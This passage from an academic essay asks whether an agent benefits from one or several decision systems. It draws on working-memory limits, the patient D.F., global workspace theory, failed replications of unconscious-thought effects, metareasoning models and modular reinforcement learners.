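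The stopping rule could also be conscious. Thorstad describes an increasingly popular view on which people control their thinking largely through feelings that arise as they think, rather than through beliefs about how their thinking works. The walker may be aware of feeling that she has thought enough, even though she didn't reason her way to that feeling. The regress therefore counts against deliberating about every decision, but leaves open whether every decision could be conscious.

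### How much fits into conscious thought

Deliberation relies on working memory, which holds very little. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people couldn't silently repeat the items or group them into larger units. He concluded that young adults can hold about four units, or chunks, at once, often three to five. The psychologist George Miller's famous 1956 estimate was about seven. A chunk can contain a lot if someone already knows it well. For most Americans, the three letters "FBI" are one chunk.

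Psychologists still dispute what limits working memory. Ma, Husain and Bays (2014), in *Changing Concepts of Working Memory*, argue that it is a limited resource rather than a fixed number of slots, so people can spread it over more items but remember each less precisely. On either view, someone who compares four flats on twelve features each has 48 facts to consider and can't keep them all clearly in mind. She can still decide consciously by taking them in turn or writing them down, but this is slow.

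A second limit appears when two choices overlap. In a typical experiment, people press one key to identify a tone and another to identify a letter. When the letter comes very soon after the tone, they respond to it more slowly, often by about 300 milliseconds. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler's *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) attributes it to a bottleneck. People can perceive the letter while they are still dealing with the tone, but they can't select the second response until they have selected the first.

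If it takes *p₁* milliseconds to perceive the tone, *c₁* to choose a response to it and *p₂* to perceive the letter, and the letter appears *s* milliseconds after the tone, the second choice has to wait for

$$w = \max(0,\; p_1 + c_1 - p_2 - s)$$

If each act of perception takes 100 milliseconds, the choice takes 300 and the gap is 50, the wait is 250 milliseconds. If the gap is 300 or more, there is no wait.

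On these illustrative numbers, a mind that sent every choice through the bottleneck could make about three simple choices a second. A walker who takes two steps a second would use 60 per cent of that capacity deciding where to put her feet. But people can talk while they walk, which suggests that practised movements make little use of the bottleneck. Schumacher and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, found that after practice some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay.

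The delay isn't a direct measure of consciousness, and people seem largely unaware of it. When Corallo and colleagues (2008), in *Limits on Introspection*, asked people to estimate their own response times in such an experiment, the estimates left out the waiting. Looking at behaviour as a whole, Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information a second while their senses take in about a billion. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) That gap can't all be due to consciousness, since the figure for behaviour includes skilled typing, which is largely automatic. But it does mean that something has to discard nearly all the sensory information before deliberation could begin.

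### The woman who could post a card

*A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, a 1991 paper by Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues, describes a woman whose vision guided a movement without the corresponding conscious perception. The woman, known as D.F., had brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. She could see colours and textures but couldn't recognise shapes.

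The researchers showed her a slot that they could turn to different angles. She did badly when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, but when they asked her to post the card, she turned it to the right angle as she reached and put it through almost as well as people without brain damage. Similarly, she couldn't indicate a block's width with her finger and thumb, but she opened them by a suitable amount when she reached to pick it up.

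Milner and Goodale explained the case by two pathways in the brain. The lower pathway, which was badly damaged in D.F., supports conscious recognition of objects. The upper pathway, which was largely spared, uses vision to guide movement.

Later researchers questioned how sharp the contrast was. In *No Dissociation Between Perception and Action in Patient DF When Haptic Feedback Is Withdrawn*, Thomas Schenk (2012) used a mirror so that D.F. saw an object in one place and reached for it in another. When there was nothing to touch, her grip no longer matched the size of the object she saw. Schenk proposed that touch had been helping her correct her grip from one trial to the next. Milner and Goodale replied that grasping at empty air is a kind of mime, which relies on the damaged pathway.

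Whitwell and colleagues (2014), in *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, tested this by placing an object of constant width behind the mirror while the visible width changed. DF could no longer use touch to learn the size of what she saw, but her grip still matched it. That favours the original account of her grasping, though it doesn't show that her movements were normal in every respect. Himmelbach and colleagues (2012), in *20 Years Later*, compared her results with those of a larger number of healthy people and found more impairment in her actions than the early reports had suggested. Such differences matter because so much of the argument rests on one patient.

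Even on the original account, D.F. doesn't clearly have two decision systems. She understood the request and decided to post the card, and unconscious vision then supplied the angle of her wrist. Milner and Goodale themselves compare this to a human operator picking out a target for a distant robot, which then computes its own movements. Her case counts against the view that a person consciously decides every feature of an action, but a single conscious system could still have chosen the action itself.

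### Many processors and one stage

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), turns this division of labour into a general account of the mind. In this theory, many specialised processes, such as those that handle faces, word meanings or balance, work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a shared workspace with very little capacity. Whatever enters it becomes conscious and available to all the other processes.

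So when the walker sees the curved shape, one process matches it to a snake, another registers its bark-like texture, and a third retrieves the memory of last night's storm. None of them can combine all three pieces of information. Once the shape is on the stage, each can contribute, and she concludes that it is a fallen branch. On this theory, the stage's small capacity is useful because the processes can work on the same problem only if the stage holds one problem at a time. The theory can also explain the refractory period as the time a second task spends waiting for the stage.

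Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A Neuronal Model of a Global Workspace in Effortful Cognitive Tasks*, simulated a global workspace with artificial neurons. The workspace became active when the network faced a new and difficult task, and its activity fell as the task became routine.

The theory doesn't settle how many decision systems an agent has. By the earlier criterion for arbitration, the walker has one if she weighs the possible acts on the shared stage, and several if the stage only gives control to whichever process sends the strongest signal. Once a routine task no longer needs the stage, a process that handles it from start to finish may be a separate decision system.

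Recent evidence on the neural version of workspace theory is mixed. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, because the contents of consciousness change at that moment, but the researchers mostly didn't find it. Some details that people consciously saw also left little trace in frontal areas. Integrated information theory, the rival, failed some of its tests too. These results are evidence about where and when consciousness arises in the brain, and much less about whether a shared workspace is a good way to organise decisions.

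### Does unconscious thought choose better?

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went much further than the workspace theorists, proposing in 2004 that unconscious processes are better than conscious deliberation at making complex choices (Replication Index, *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline*, 2022). The idea has some appeal because working memory is small. If conscious thought can handle only a few facts at once, perhaps a process without that limit could weigh all 48.

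In the best-known experiment, which Dijksterhuis and colleagues published in 2006, people read about four cars. In the complex version, each car had twelve features, and the best car had the most good ones. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. The distracted group chose the best car more often. Dijksterhuis concluded that they had kept thinking about the cars unconsciously.

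Other researchers struggled to reproduce this. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) repeated the study with 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for distraction. His meta-analysis of 17 experiments also found little evidence of one. Strick and colleagues (2011) did find a benefit in a larger meta-analysis, and identified conditions that seemed to strengthen it. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) ran new experiments based on that analysis and reported further failures to reproduce the effect.

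*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reports a replication with 399 people, run under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. It found no advantage for the distracted group. The paper also reports a new meta-analysis, in which the positive results came from studies with small samples. The results of small studies vary widely around the true effect by chance. If journals mostly publish the positive ones, the published average will show a benefit even when there is none, while the results of large studies will stay close to zero. The paper concludes that there is "no reliable support" for the claim that a diversion leads to better decisions than deliberation.

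Doctors don't seem to benefit from distraction either. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) covers medical decisions by experts and novices and found no significant gain in accuracy. According to Replication Index, the number of new publications on unconscious thought has slowly declined since 2011, but citations have continued to rise.

The failed replications don't show that deliberation is better than distraction, and they can't show how much unconscious processing took place in either group. *The Deliberation-Without-Attention Effect* (Lassiter et al., 2009) argues that people form an impression of each car as they read about it. The distracted group may then report that impression without having thought unconsciously about the cars while solving the anagrams.

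The earlier experiments may also have handicapped the deliberators by making them think for four minutes instead of letting them decide when to stop. Payne and colleagues (2008), in *Boundary Conditions on Unconscious Thought in Complex Decision Making*, let some people deliberate for as long as they liked. These people did at least as well as the distracted group, and better when the sizes of the payoffs mattered.

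## When do two procedures beat one?

When thinking takes time and effort and sometimes goes wrong, a second decision procedure can be worth having. Its value depends on the decisions the agent faces and on how much time and effort it takes to choose between the procedures. Every agent in this section has one set of goals, so any advantage must come from how the agent computes its choices.

### Easy and hard decisions

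Suppose that 80 per cent of an agent's decisions are easy and 20 per cent are hard. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. The fast procedure costs nothing and is right on 95 per cent of easy decisions and 60 per cent of hard ones. The slow procedure is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds, but each use costs 0.10. The average scores are then:

- fast alone: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88
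- slow alone: 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89
- fast for every easy decision and slow for every hard one: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.938

Before accounting for sorting easy decisions from hard ones, having both procedures adds 0.048 per decision to the agent's payoff compared with having only the slow one. If sorting lowers the payoff by more than that, the agent should use the slow procedure for every decision.

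Sorting can also go wrong. An easy decision that goes to the slow procedure loses 0.06, and a hard one that goes to the fast procedure loses 0.29. If the agent missorts both kinds at the same rate *e*, it loses

$$0.8e \times 0.06 + 0.2e \times 0.29 = 0.106e$$

Missorting cancels the whole advantage of two procedures when the error rate *e* reaches about 45 per cent, so if sorting uses no resources, it only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If the resources used to sort each decision reduce the advantage by *s*, two procedures are still better as long as *s* + 0.106*e* is below 0.048. For an agent that missorts one decision in five, *s* can be almost 0.027.

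Using the fast procedure on a hard decision does nearly five times as much harm as using the slow one on an easy decision, so an agent in doubt should lean towards the slow procedure. On these numbers, it should use the slow procedure whenever the chance that a decision is hard exceeds 0.06/(0.06 + 0.29), or about 17 per cent.

The benefit of having two procedures depends as much on the mix of decisions as on the resources used to sort them. If a share *h* of decisions is hard, perfect sorting gains the smaller of 0.29*h* and 0.06(1 − *h*) over the better single procedure. The gain peaks at just under 0.05, when about 17 per cent of decisions are hard. It is 0.003 when 1 per cent are hard and 0.006 when 90 per cent are, so an agent whose decisions are nearly all alike might as well use the one procedure that suits them.

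### Thinking about how to think

In principle, an agent could do better than assigning each decision to one of two procedures. It could judge before each step of thought whether that step was worth taking. This is *rational metareasoning*, which means choosing computations to maximise the reward from the resulting decisions minus a penalty for the computation used.

*Learning to select computations* extends the stopping problem described earlier to the choice of what to compute next. A computation's value is how much the agent can expect its final decision to improve if it does that computation and then continues optimally, minus the penalty for the whole sequence of computations.

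The paper's running example is an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each simulation she runs gives a noisy estimate of the damage to one city, but she doesn't have time to run them all. To value the first simulation exactly, she would have to work out what she would do after each possible result, then after each result of the next simulation, and so on. With ten cities, 20 simulations and only two possible results for each, there are about 10²⁶ sequences to consider. Even if she groups sequences that leave her with the same evidence, she still has more than 100 billion cases.

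One shortcut is to look only one computation ahead. This works when each further computation adds less than the one before, but otherwise it can end deliberation too soon, as in the earlier stopping-rule example.

### Why not 93 systems?

Another way to avoid the full calculation is to limit the options. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) suggest that people may metareason only over a small set of cognitive systems, each of which performs a different amount of computation. Such a person only picks a system for each problem, so she doesn't need to evaluate every step of thought. Milli et al. then ask how many systems a bounded-optimal agent should have and what those systems should be like.

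One can write the trade-off as

$$\max_{n,\,k_1,\dots,k_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_{i}\left(R(k_i,\theta) - c\,k_i\right)\right] - m(n)$$

Here *θ* is the kind of problem the agent meets, *kᵢ* is the amount of computation that system *i* performs, *R* is the agent's expected reward from using that system, *c* is the penalty per unit of computation, and *m(n)* is the penalty for choosing among *n* systems. In the inner maximum, the agent chooses a system for one problem, and in the outer maximum, the designer chooses how many systems to build, and which. An extra system can't reduce the first term, because the agent can ignore it, but it increases the last term.

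Milli and colleagues explored this trade-off in two simulated settings. The first is a one-off decision between two alternatives. To see how the number of systems could matter there, suppose that an agent compares the alternatives by imagining how things would turn out. Each imagined trial favours the better alternative 70 per cent of the time, and the agent goes with the majority. One trial then gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, five give it 84 per cent of the time, and fifteen 95 per cent. Each trial costs 5p. A third of the agent's decisions are worth £1 if it gets them right, a third are worth £3, and a third are worth £10. These are the best designs with one, two and three systems:

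| Number of systems | Imagined trials in each | Average result before the cost of selection | Gain from the extra system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | £3.76 | |
| Two | 5 and 15 | £3.87 | 11p |
| Three | 1, 7 and 15 | £3.89 | 2.5p |

A fourth system would not help, because there are only three kinds of decision. If each extra system adds less than 2.5p to the cost of selection, the agent should have three. If it adds between 2.5p and 11p, two is best, and above 11p, one is best. If every decision were worth £3, the agent should always imagine seven trials and would gain nothing from a second system, however little selection cost.

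The second setting is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of a task with several stages. Each act brings some reward and changes the situation partly by chance, so the agent has to look ahead. From the two settings, Milli and colleagues conclude that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how many resources metareasoning uses. When two systems are best, one is fast but error-prone and the other is slow but accurate.

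*A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* describes a plausible range of conditions in which the best fast system does not deliberate at all. The slow system paired with it deliberates and has higher expected accuracy.

Part of the match with psychologists' two types of thinking is close to inevitable. An agent would never choose a system that was slower than another and no more accurate on any kind of problem. So when two systems differ only in how much they compute and both are worth keeping, the faster one must be less accurate on some problems. The more informative results are that two systems can be best even when a designer could have had more, and that the faster of the two may do best without deliberating. A designer can use these results to decide what to build once she knows how many resources it takes to select between systems, but that is hard to measure in a human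 brain.

### The price of choosing a system

Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) point out that "metareasoning" need not involve reasoning about which system to use. Their analysis applies to any selection method that requires more resources as the number of systems grows, including simple learned associations between problems and systems.

An agent takes longer to learn which system works best on each kind of problem when it has more systems to try, and it makes mistakes while it learns. Suppose it has to try each system 20 times on each of 50 kinds of problem before it knows which works best. It needs 2,000 trials with two systems and 93,000 with 93, and in most of the 93,000 it uses the wrong system.

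Some experiments support the idea that people learn which way of thinking suits which problem. Lieder's *Beyond bounded rationality* (2018) reports experiments in which people gradually made better use of their time and mental resources. Lieder also compared human decisions with the best shortcuts for a mind with limited resources, and estimated that people were on average at most 88 per cent as good as they could be by that standard.

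An agent that switches between an error-prone system and an accurate one will sometimes judge similar cases differently. Some writers have taken such inconsistency in people as a sign of irrationality, but Milli and colleagues reply that it might reflect a rational use of limited resources. The worked example supports that possibility. Even with perfect sorting, the agent gets 5 per cent of its easy decisions wrong, although thinking about them would cut that to 1 per cent. It is right to accept those errors because the extra accuracy isn't worth the thinking it would take. The example doesn't show that any particular human error is rational in this way, since bad sorting also causes errors.

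### When the procedures have different information

In the examples so far, the two procedures could have used the same evidence. A second possible reason to have both is that each has information the other lacks.

Cunningham (2013), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, begins with a simple version of this idea that is common in psychology and economics. Someone has to estimate the value *v* of something. System 1 sees only the surface features *x* and produces the best estimate it can from them. System 2 also takes account of more abstract information *z*, but using it costs effort:

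$$E_1 = E[v \mid x], \qquad E_2 = E[v \mid x, z]$$

The person uses System 2 only when enough is at stake. Both systems have the same preferences, and both make the best possible use of the evidence they have. System 1 makes mistakes only because it has just part of the evidence. The walker's jump fits this description if *x* is the curved outline and *z* includes what she remembers about last night's storm.

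Cunningham thinks this simple model fails to explain two facts about human judgement. If errors came from not bothering to use System 2, they should vanish when the stakes are high, but many persist. Errors also often vanish when people judge two cases side by side, which the model doesn't predict. He explains these facts by proposing that System 1 also has private knowledge, so System 2 can observe System 1's verdict but not the knowledge behind it.

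He illustrates this with a collector who goes to an auction of baseball cards with his sister. She remembers what every card is worth but can't recognise a forgery. The collector can, but he doesn't know the prices, and she will only give him one figure for a whole packet. Two packets contain the same genuine cards plus one forgery each, a Babe Ruth in the first and a Ty Cobb in the second.

Suppose the collector expects the genuine cards to be worth $30 and a real card in place of the forgery to be worth another $30, and is equally unsure of both values. His sister values the first packet at $70, which is $10 more than he expected. He can't tell which cards account for the extra $10, so he attributes half of it to the genuine ones and bids $35. On another day she values the second packet at $50, and by the same reasoning he bids $25. The forgery has changed his bid even though he knows it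 is worthless. If he sees both packets together, he realises that the difference must come from the forgeries, and he bids $30 for each.

This explains well how a careful thinker can be inconsistent, but it isn't an argument for having two systems. The collector would do better with both his sister's memory and his own eye for forgeries. More information never makes an ideal estimate worse on average, so a single system with all the evidence would do at least as well as either of Cunningham's two. Cunningham assumes the division to explain human errors and doesn't claim that it is a good design.

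The model supports using two systems only if we also assume that information is hard to move between them. That is plausible for some kinds of knowledge. Most people struggle to name an English word with five vowels in a row, but they immediately recognise "queueing" as one. Their knowledge of spelling is in a form that suits recognition but is hard to search deliberately. Moving information can also take too long, as it would if the sister had to recite the price of every card she knew during the auction.

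### When each part can handle only so much

In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) study how best to organise an agent made of several units when every unit has a limit. They take up a version of the design argument from the economists John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom, who observed that a firm would not need several managers if each could process unlimited information instantly and for free.

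They measure how much a unit processes by how far it has to move from its default behaviour in response to the situation. If *q* is its default policy and *P* is its policy once it has taken in the situation, the unit solves

$$\max_P\ \langle U \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle D_{KL}(P \,\|\, q) \rangle \le D_0$$

where the angle brackets stand for averages, *U* is utility, and *D* with subscript *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The limit *D*₀ can be expressed in bits.

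Suppose four situations are equally likely and each requires a different act. A unit that starts with no preference among the acts needs two bits to get every case right. If it is limited to one bit, it can be right at most about 81 per cent of the time. But three units limited to one bit each can be right every time. A coordinator uses its bit to pass the case to one of two specialists. Each specialist knows only two of the acts and uses its bit to choose between them.

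Gottwald and Braun compared different arrangements of units across a wide range of tasks and limits. They found that hierarchies with specialists at the bottom and coordinators above them generally did best. Specialisation makes each unit more efficient because it has fewer tasks, but then something has to decide which unit takes which task. By the earlier criterion for arbitration, such a hierarchy has several decision systems, all serving the same utility function, when the coordinator only assigns the case and leaves the choice of act to the specialist.

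This result depends on the limit on each unit. In the example, a single unit with two bits would also have been right every time. So the result is a reason for several systems only if adding units is easier than enlarging one. That may well be true of a firm, since nobody can double a manager's working memory. Whether it is true of a brain or a machine depends on the hardware.

### A model of overriding

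Economists have also modelled what an agent with two systems would choose, without asking whether it should have two. In Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, System 2 controls the decision with probability *α* and always picks the best option. Otherwise System 1 picks at random, with each option's chance in proportion to its attractiveness. The probability of choosing option *x* from a set *S* is

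$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} w(y)} + \alpha\, b(x,S)$$

where *w(x)* is the attractiveness of *x*, and *b(x,S)* is 1 if *x* is the best option in the set and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that cake, an apple and nuts have attractiveness 6, 3 and 1, that a customer prefers nuts on reflection, and that *α* is 0.4. System 1 alone would choose cake 60 per cent of the time. With both systems the customer chooses nuts 46 per cent of the time, cake 36 per cent and the apple 18 per cent.

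In this basic form the customer would be better off without System 1, because System 2 is always right and has no cost. Masatlioglu and Vu also offer an interpretation in which selecting an option is costly. System 1 acts first, choosing so as to minimise the expected cost of selection, which is lower for attractive options. If the result is unsatisfactory, System 2 requires a certain amount of improvement, and System 1 minimises its cost under that constraint. A larger required improvement corresponds to a higher *α*. The override thus sets a minimum standard for System 1, so the agent doesn't have to replace it altogether.

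The formula fitted one set of data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models did. But Masatlioglu and Vu show that the formula can be interpreted in other ways. For example, *α* could be the probability that a shopper remembers which option was best last time. So a good fit shows that people's choices look like a mixture, but not whether two decision systems produced it.

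### One procedure with adjustable effort

Someone who favours a single system can accept most of these results and still deny that an agent needs two. A single procedure could run briefly on some problems and longer on others. In the example with imagined trials, an agent with one procedure could imagine one trial for a £1 decision, seven for a £3 decision and fifteen for a £10 decision. It would earn £3.89 on average before the cost of selection, the same as the agent with three systems, because it would imagine the same number of trials for each decision.

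This reply is a strong objection to the first simulations by Milli and colleagues, who distinguish their systems by how much computation each performs. A decision system, in the sense used here, has its own method of choosing. A system that simulates five trials and one that simulates fifteen use the same method. So if the systems differ only in how much they compute, the finding that two are best is better described as a reason to give one procedure only two settings.

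Adjustable effort can also save some computation. Suppose an agent plans to imagine three trials and follow the majority. If the first two agree, the third can't change the result, so the agent can stop. If each trial is right 70 per cent of the time, the first two agree in 58 per cent of cases, so the agent needs 2.42 trials on average instead of three, with no loss of accuracy. An agent that fixes its amount of computation in advance can't use what it learns along the way to stop early.

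Of course, adjusting the effort is itself a choice, and it has a cost too. The agent has to know that a decision is worth £10 before it can give it £10 worth of thought. But this cost may not grow with the number of settings in the way that Milli and colleagues assume. *Learning to select computations* describes an algorithm that learns when and what to compute. The algorithm relies on the fact that the benefit of further thought usually lies between two quantities that are easier to work out. One is the benefit of doing a single computation and then deciding at once. The other is the benefit of having perfect information. The algorithm estimates the value of a computation as

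$$\widehat{V} = w_1 V_{\text{one step}} + w_2 V_{\text{relevant}} + w_3 V_{\text{perfect}} - w_4 C$$

where *C* is the cost of the computation and the middle quantity is the benefit of perfect information about only those facts that the computation bears on. The first three weights add up to 1, so the algorithm has just three numbers to learn, however many different amounts of thinking they end up producing.

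In one test the algorithm divided its computations among several options before choosing one. It achieved 99.1 per cent of the best possible performance and usually found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than ten rounds of adjustment. It also proved useful in the tornado problem, even counting the time it spent on metareasoning. Most of these were toy problems, so they don't show that metareasoning generally takes little computation. But an agent needn't learn about each level of effort separately, because it can apply some of what it learns from thinking for seven steps to thinking for nine.

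Adjustable effort is a real alternative to having two systems, rather than just another description of them, if every setting uses the same method on the same information and the agent can also use the settings in between. For example, a chess program that can search four or twelve moves ahead can also stop at seven. Its later answers build on its earlier ones, and any fault in the search affects shallow and deep searches alike. The same is true of an AI model that can reason at greater or lesser length, if only the length changes.

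Treating two procedures as one with an adjustable effort setting is only a redescription if the lowest setting works by a different method. In the example of easy and hard decisions, suppose the fast procedure looks up remembered answers and the slow one calculates. A designer could put both in a box and add a control marked "effort", with 0 for the memory and 1 for the calculation. The agent would still score 0.938 with perfect sorting and would still lose its advantage if sorting lowered its score by more than 0.048. The control would have no settings between 0 and 1, and the memory would still work if the calculator broke, so the box would contain two decision systems and an arbiter. The fast system in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* may also work by a different method from the slow one, because an agent that doesn't deliberate has to get its answer from somewhere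 else, such as a habit or a stored value.

Adjustable effort has another problem in Cunningham's model. If some of an agent's knowledge is available only to its fast process, the slow process won't find it by running longer. More effort would then reduce some errors but not others, as he thinks happens in people when the stakes go up.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which of the two designs an agent has. Suppose an agent under moderate time pressure gets 80 per cent of hard decisions right. It might have a single procedure running at a middle setting, or it might be using the fast procedure from the worked example about half the time and the slow one otherwise, which would also average about 80 per cent. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to look at more than the average, for instance at whether the answers fall into a quick group and a slow group, or at what the agent can still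 do when one part isn't working.

A deliberative procedure takes at least one step even at its lowest setting, so adjusting it can't help when a single step is too slow. If one step of deliberation takes a walker 300 milliseconds and a snake can strike in 200, she needs a method that doesn't include that step.

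## Can parts with different goals make a better agent?

Every agent in the previous section had one set of goals, however many procedures it used. People seem different. Someone can want to eat, sleep and impress her colleagues on the same evening, and each aim calls for a different act. A designer could combine the aims into one measure of success and have every part of the agent work towards it, or give each part its own aim and let the parts compete. Competition may be the better design for some agents, even some with only one overall purpose, although it looks wasteful and may expose the agent to a money pump.

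### Conflict inside a design with one purpose

Livnat and Pippenger showed that physiological limits can make a brain with conflicting parts the best one. Those parts can be "selfish" agents even though the whole system serves a single purpose. Biologists usually attribute conflict within a group to its members having their own offspring, which lets selection favour one member at the expense of another. In Livnat and Pippenger's analysis, conflict can appear within the collective even though selection acts only on the collective as a whole.

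A limit on the information each part can take in is enough to produce something like this, as an invented example shows. Each morning an animal can visit a berry patch or a stream, but not both. Its shortages of food and water are each 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally likely. A visit earns points equal to the shortage it relieves, and the animal's designer wants only the highest total. Her components are so simple that each can detect only one of the two shortages.

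If the animal has one component, which reads the food gauge, it should go to the berries when the shortage of food is 3 and to the stream when the shortage is 1. When the shortage is 2, both choices are equally good. This policy earns an average of 2.33 points a morning.

Now suppose there are two components, one for each gauge, and each can only pull or not pull. The food component pulls when its shortage is 3, and the water component pulls when its shortage is 2 or 3. The animal goes to the stream if only the water component pulls, and otherwise to the berries. It then always relieves the larger shortage, or either one if they are equal, and earns 2.44 points on average, the most any design could earn. The two thresholds must differ to achieve this. If they were the same, the average would fall to 2.33, which is no better than with one component.

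When both shortages are 3, the components pull the animal in opposite directions. The food component would pull towards the berries however thirsty the animal was, so one can describe it as a subagent that cares only about food. If the designer could use a component that read both gauges and compared them, that component would earn 2.44 points by itself without any conflict, so conflict is useful here only because the limit rules out such a component.

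The example also shows that it can be hard to tell whether parts differ in their goals or only in their information. Their goals differ if they would still favor different actions after sharing all their information. If the food component would favor the same action as the other parts once it had information about the animal's thirst, it shares their goal and only lacked that information; otherwise, it has its own goal. The component in the example has no input for a second gauge, so nobody can run this test, and both descriptions fit.

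Limits on a brain also make some errors unavoidable. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, modelled networks with many components. In their model, for almost all behavioural tasks and over a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, the best possible decision-makers make systematic mistakes, which an organism repeats predictably and which don't come from uncertainty or missing information.

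A rough count makes this plausible. An organism with ten yes-or-no inputs can face 1,024 situations. If one of two acts is right in each, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tasks, or about 10³⁰⁸. With 50 components that each turn two signals into one, a designer can build at most about 10²³⁸ different networks. These networks can perform fewer than one in 10⁷⁰ of the tasks perfectly. On any other task, even the best network always picks the wrong act in at least one situation. An agent can make such mistakes without any inner conflict, so this is a separate result, but it counts heavily against the design argument's opening premise that a designer can build a procedure that picks the best act in every situation.

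Work on groups suggests that conflict between parts can help or harm the whole. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a model of simple agents that each maximise their own utility while linked by a network of constraints. Their conflicting interests generally prevent them from finding the arrangement with the highest total utility. *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* reports the opposite effect in a model where individuals gather information and decide who dominates whom, and their combined decisions produce a power structure. Conflicts of interest can make that structure reflect more accurately who would win a fight, which benefits everyone. The agents in both models are separate individuals, so neither model shows what would happen among the parts of one brain.

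### A learner for each need

Simulations allow a more direct comparison, because a researcher can build the same creature with one goal or with several. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with a simulated animal that must keep four bodily levels, such as sugar and water, near their ideal values. Biologists call this balance *homeostasis*.

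The animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It sees only the nine squares around it and its own level of each resource. With each step, every level falls by 0.004 and rises by the amount of the matching resource at the new square. The resources never run out, but an animal that stays in one corner will slowly run short of the other three. All four levels start at 0.5, and the ideal value is 5. The animal has a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

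One version of the animal has a single learner. Its reward at each step is the fall in its overall need, *D*, which Dulberg and colleagues define as

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} (h_i^* - h_i)^4}$$

where *hᵢ* is the current level of resource *i* in the body and *hᵢ** is its ideal value. The other version has four learners, and each gets a reward for only one need, the fall in (*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*)². All four learners see everything that the single learner sees, so here the parts really do have different goals rather than different information. The two versions are also about the same size, with some 1.09 million adjustable numbers each.

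Every learner estimates a value for each of the four possible moves, which is the reward it expects from making that move and carrying on from there. The version with four learners adds up their estimates and picks the move with the highest sum:

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(a)$$

*Qᵢ(a)* is learner *i*'s estimate for move *a*. Both versions also make some moves at random, because an agent that always repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better. The share of random moves starts at 100 per cent and falls to 1 per cent.

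Dulberg and colleagues varied how long this fall took, from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with a longer period of random moves. The version with four learners hardly needed any, and did at least as well as the best single learners even when its period lasted one step. They attribute this to the learners exploring for each other. When the animal is short of water, the water learner's estimates dominate the sum and the animal goes to the water, where the other three learners find out what is there.

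The single learner can therefore do about as well if the designer gives it a suitable period of random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues also found that it could reliably learn to hold its levels near a range of ideal values by the end of training, though in their direct comparison it overshot at first and took longer to settle. The settings didn't obviously disadvantage it, since the researchers chose the weight on future rewards that suited the single learner best and used it for both agents.

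In another test, the animal's body changed halfway through its life. One of its four levels was fixed at 20, far above anything the animal had experienced, so that no move could affect it. The four learners kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This test may have been harder on the single learner for a reason unrelated to the number of learners. On the published formula, the fixed level contributes a permanent 15⁴ under the square root. Suppose one other level is 1 below its ideal value and the remaining two are perfect. Before the change, restoring that level earns the single learner a reward of 1. Afterwards it earns

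$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

which is about 450 times less. The learner with responsibility for that need still earns 1. A single learner whose reward was the plain sum of the four separate rewards would also still earn 1. Some of the advantage could therefore come from how the formula combines the needs, and a comparison that used the plain sum for the single learner would show how much.

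The same research group extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), with simulations in varied environments. Agents with a subagent for each need again explored without being told to and coped with changes in their surroundings. They also still balanced their needs well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper attributes these strengths to the built-in exploration and to a more efficient way of representing the problem.

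*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the subagents in Dulberg and colleagues' paper as competing when the agent selects an action. But an agent that adds up its subagents' estimates for each move has only one decision system by the criterion for arbitration given earlier. The four subagents supply the estimates, and the agent uses the totals to compare the possible moves on their merits. Dulberg and colleagues therefore make a good case for learning about several needs separately, but not for having more than one decision system, since their design is compatible with a unified architecture.

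### When adding up goes wrong

Adding up estimates can go badly wrong when each learner calculates the value of a move as if the agent will then make the moves that learner rates highest, even though the other learners also influence those moves. The standard type of learner, which Dulberg and colleagues used, calculates values this way.

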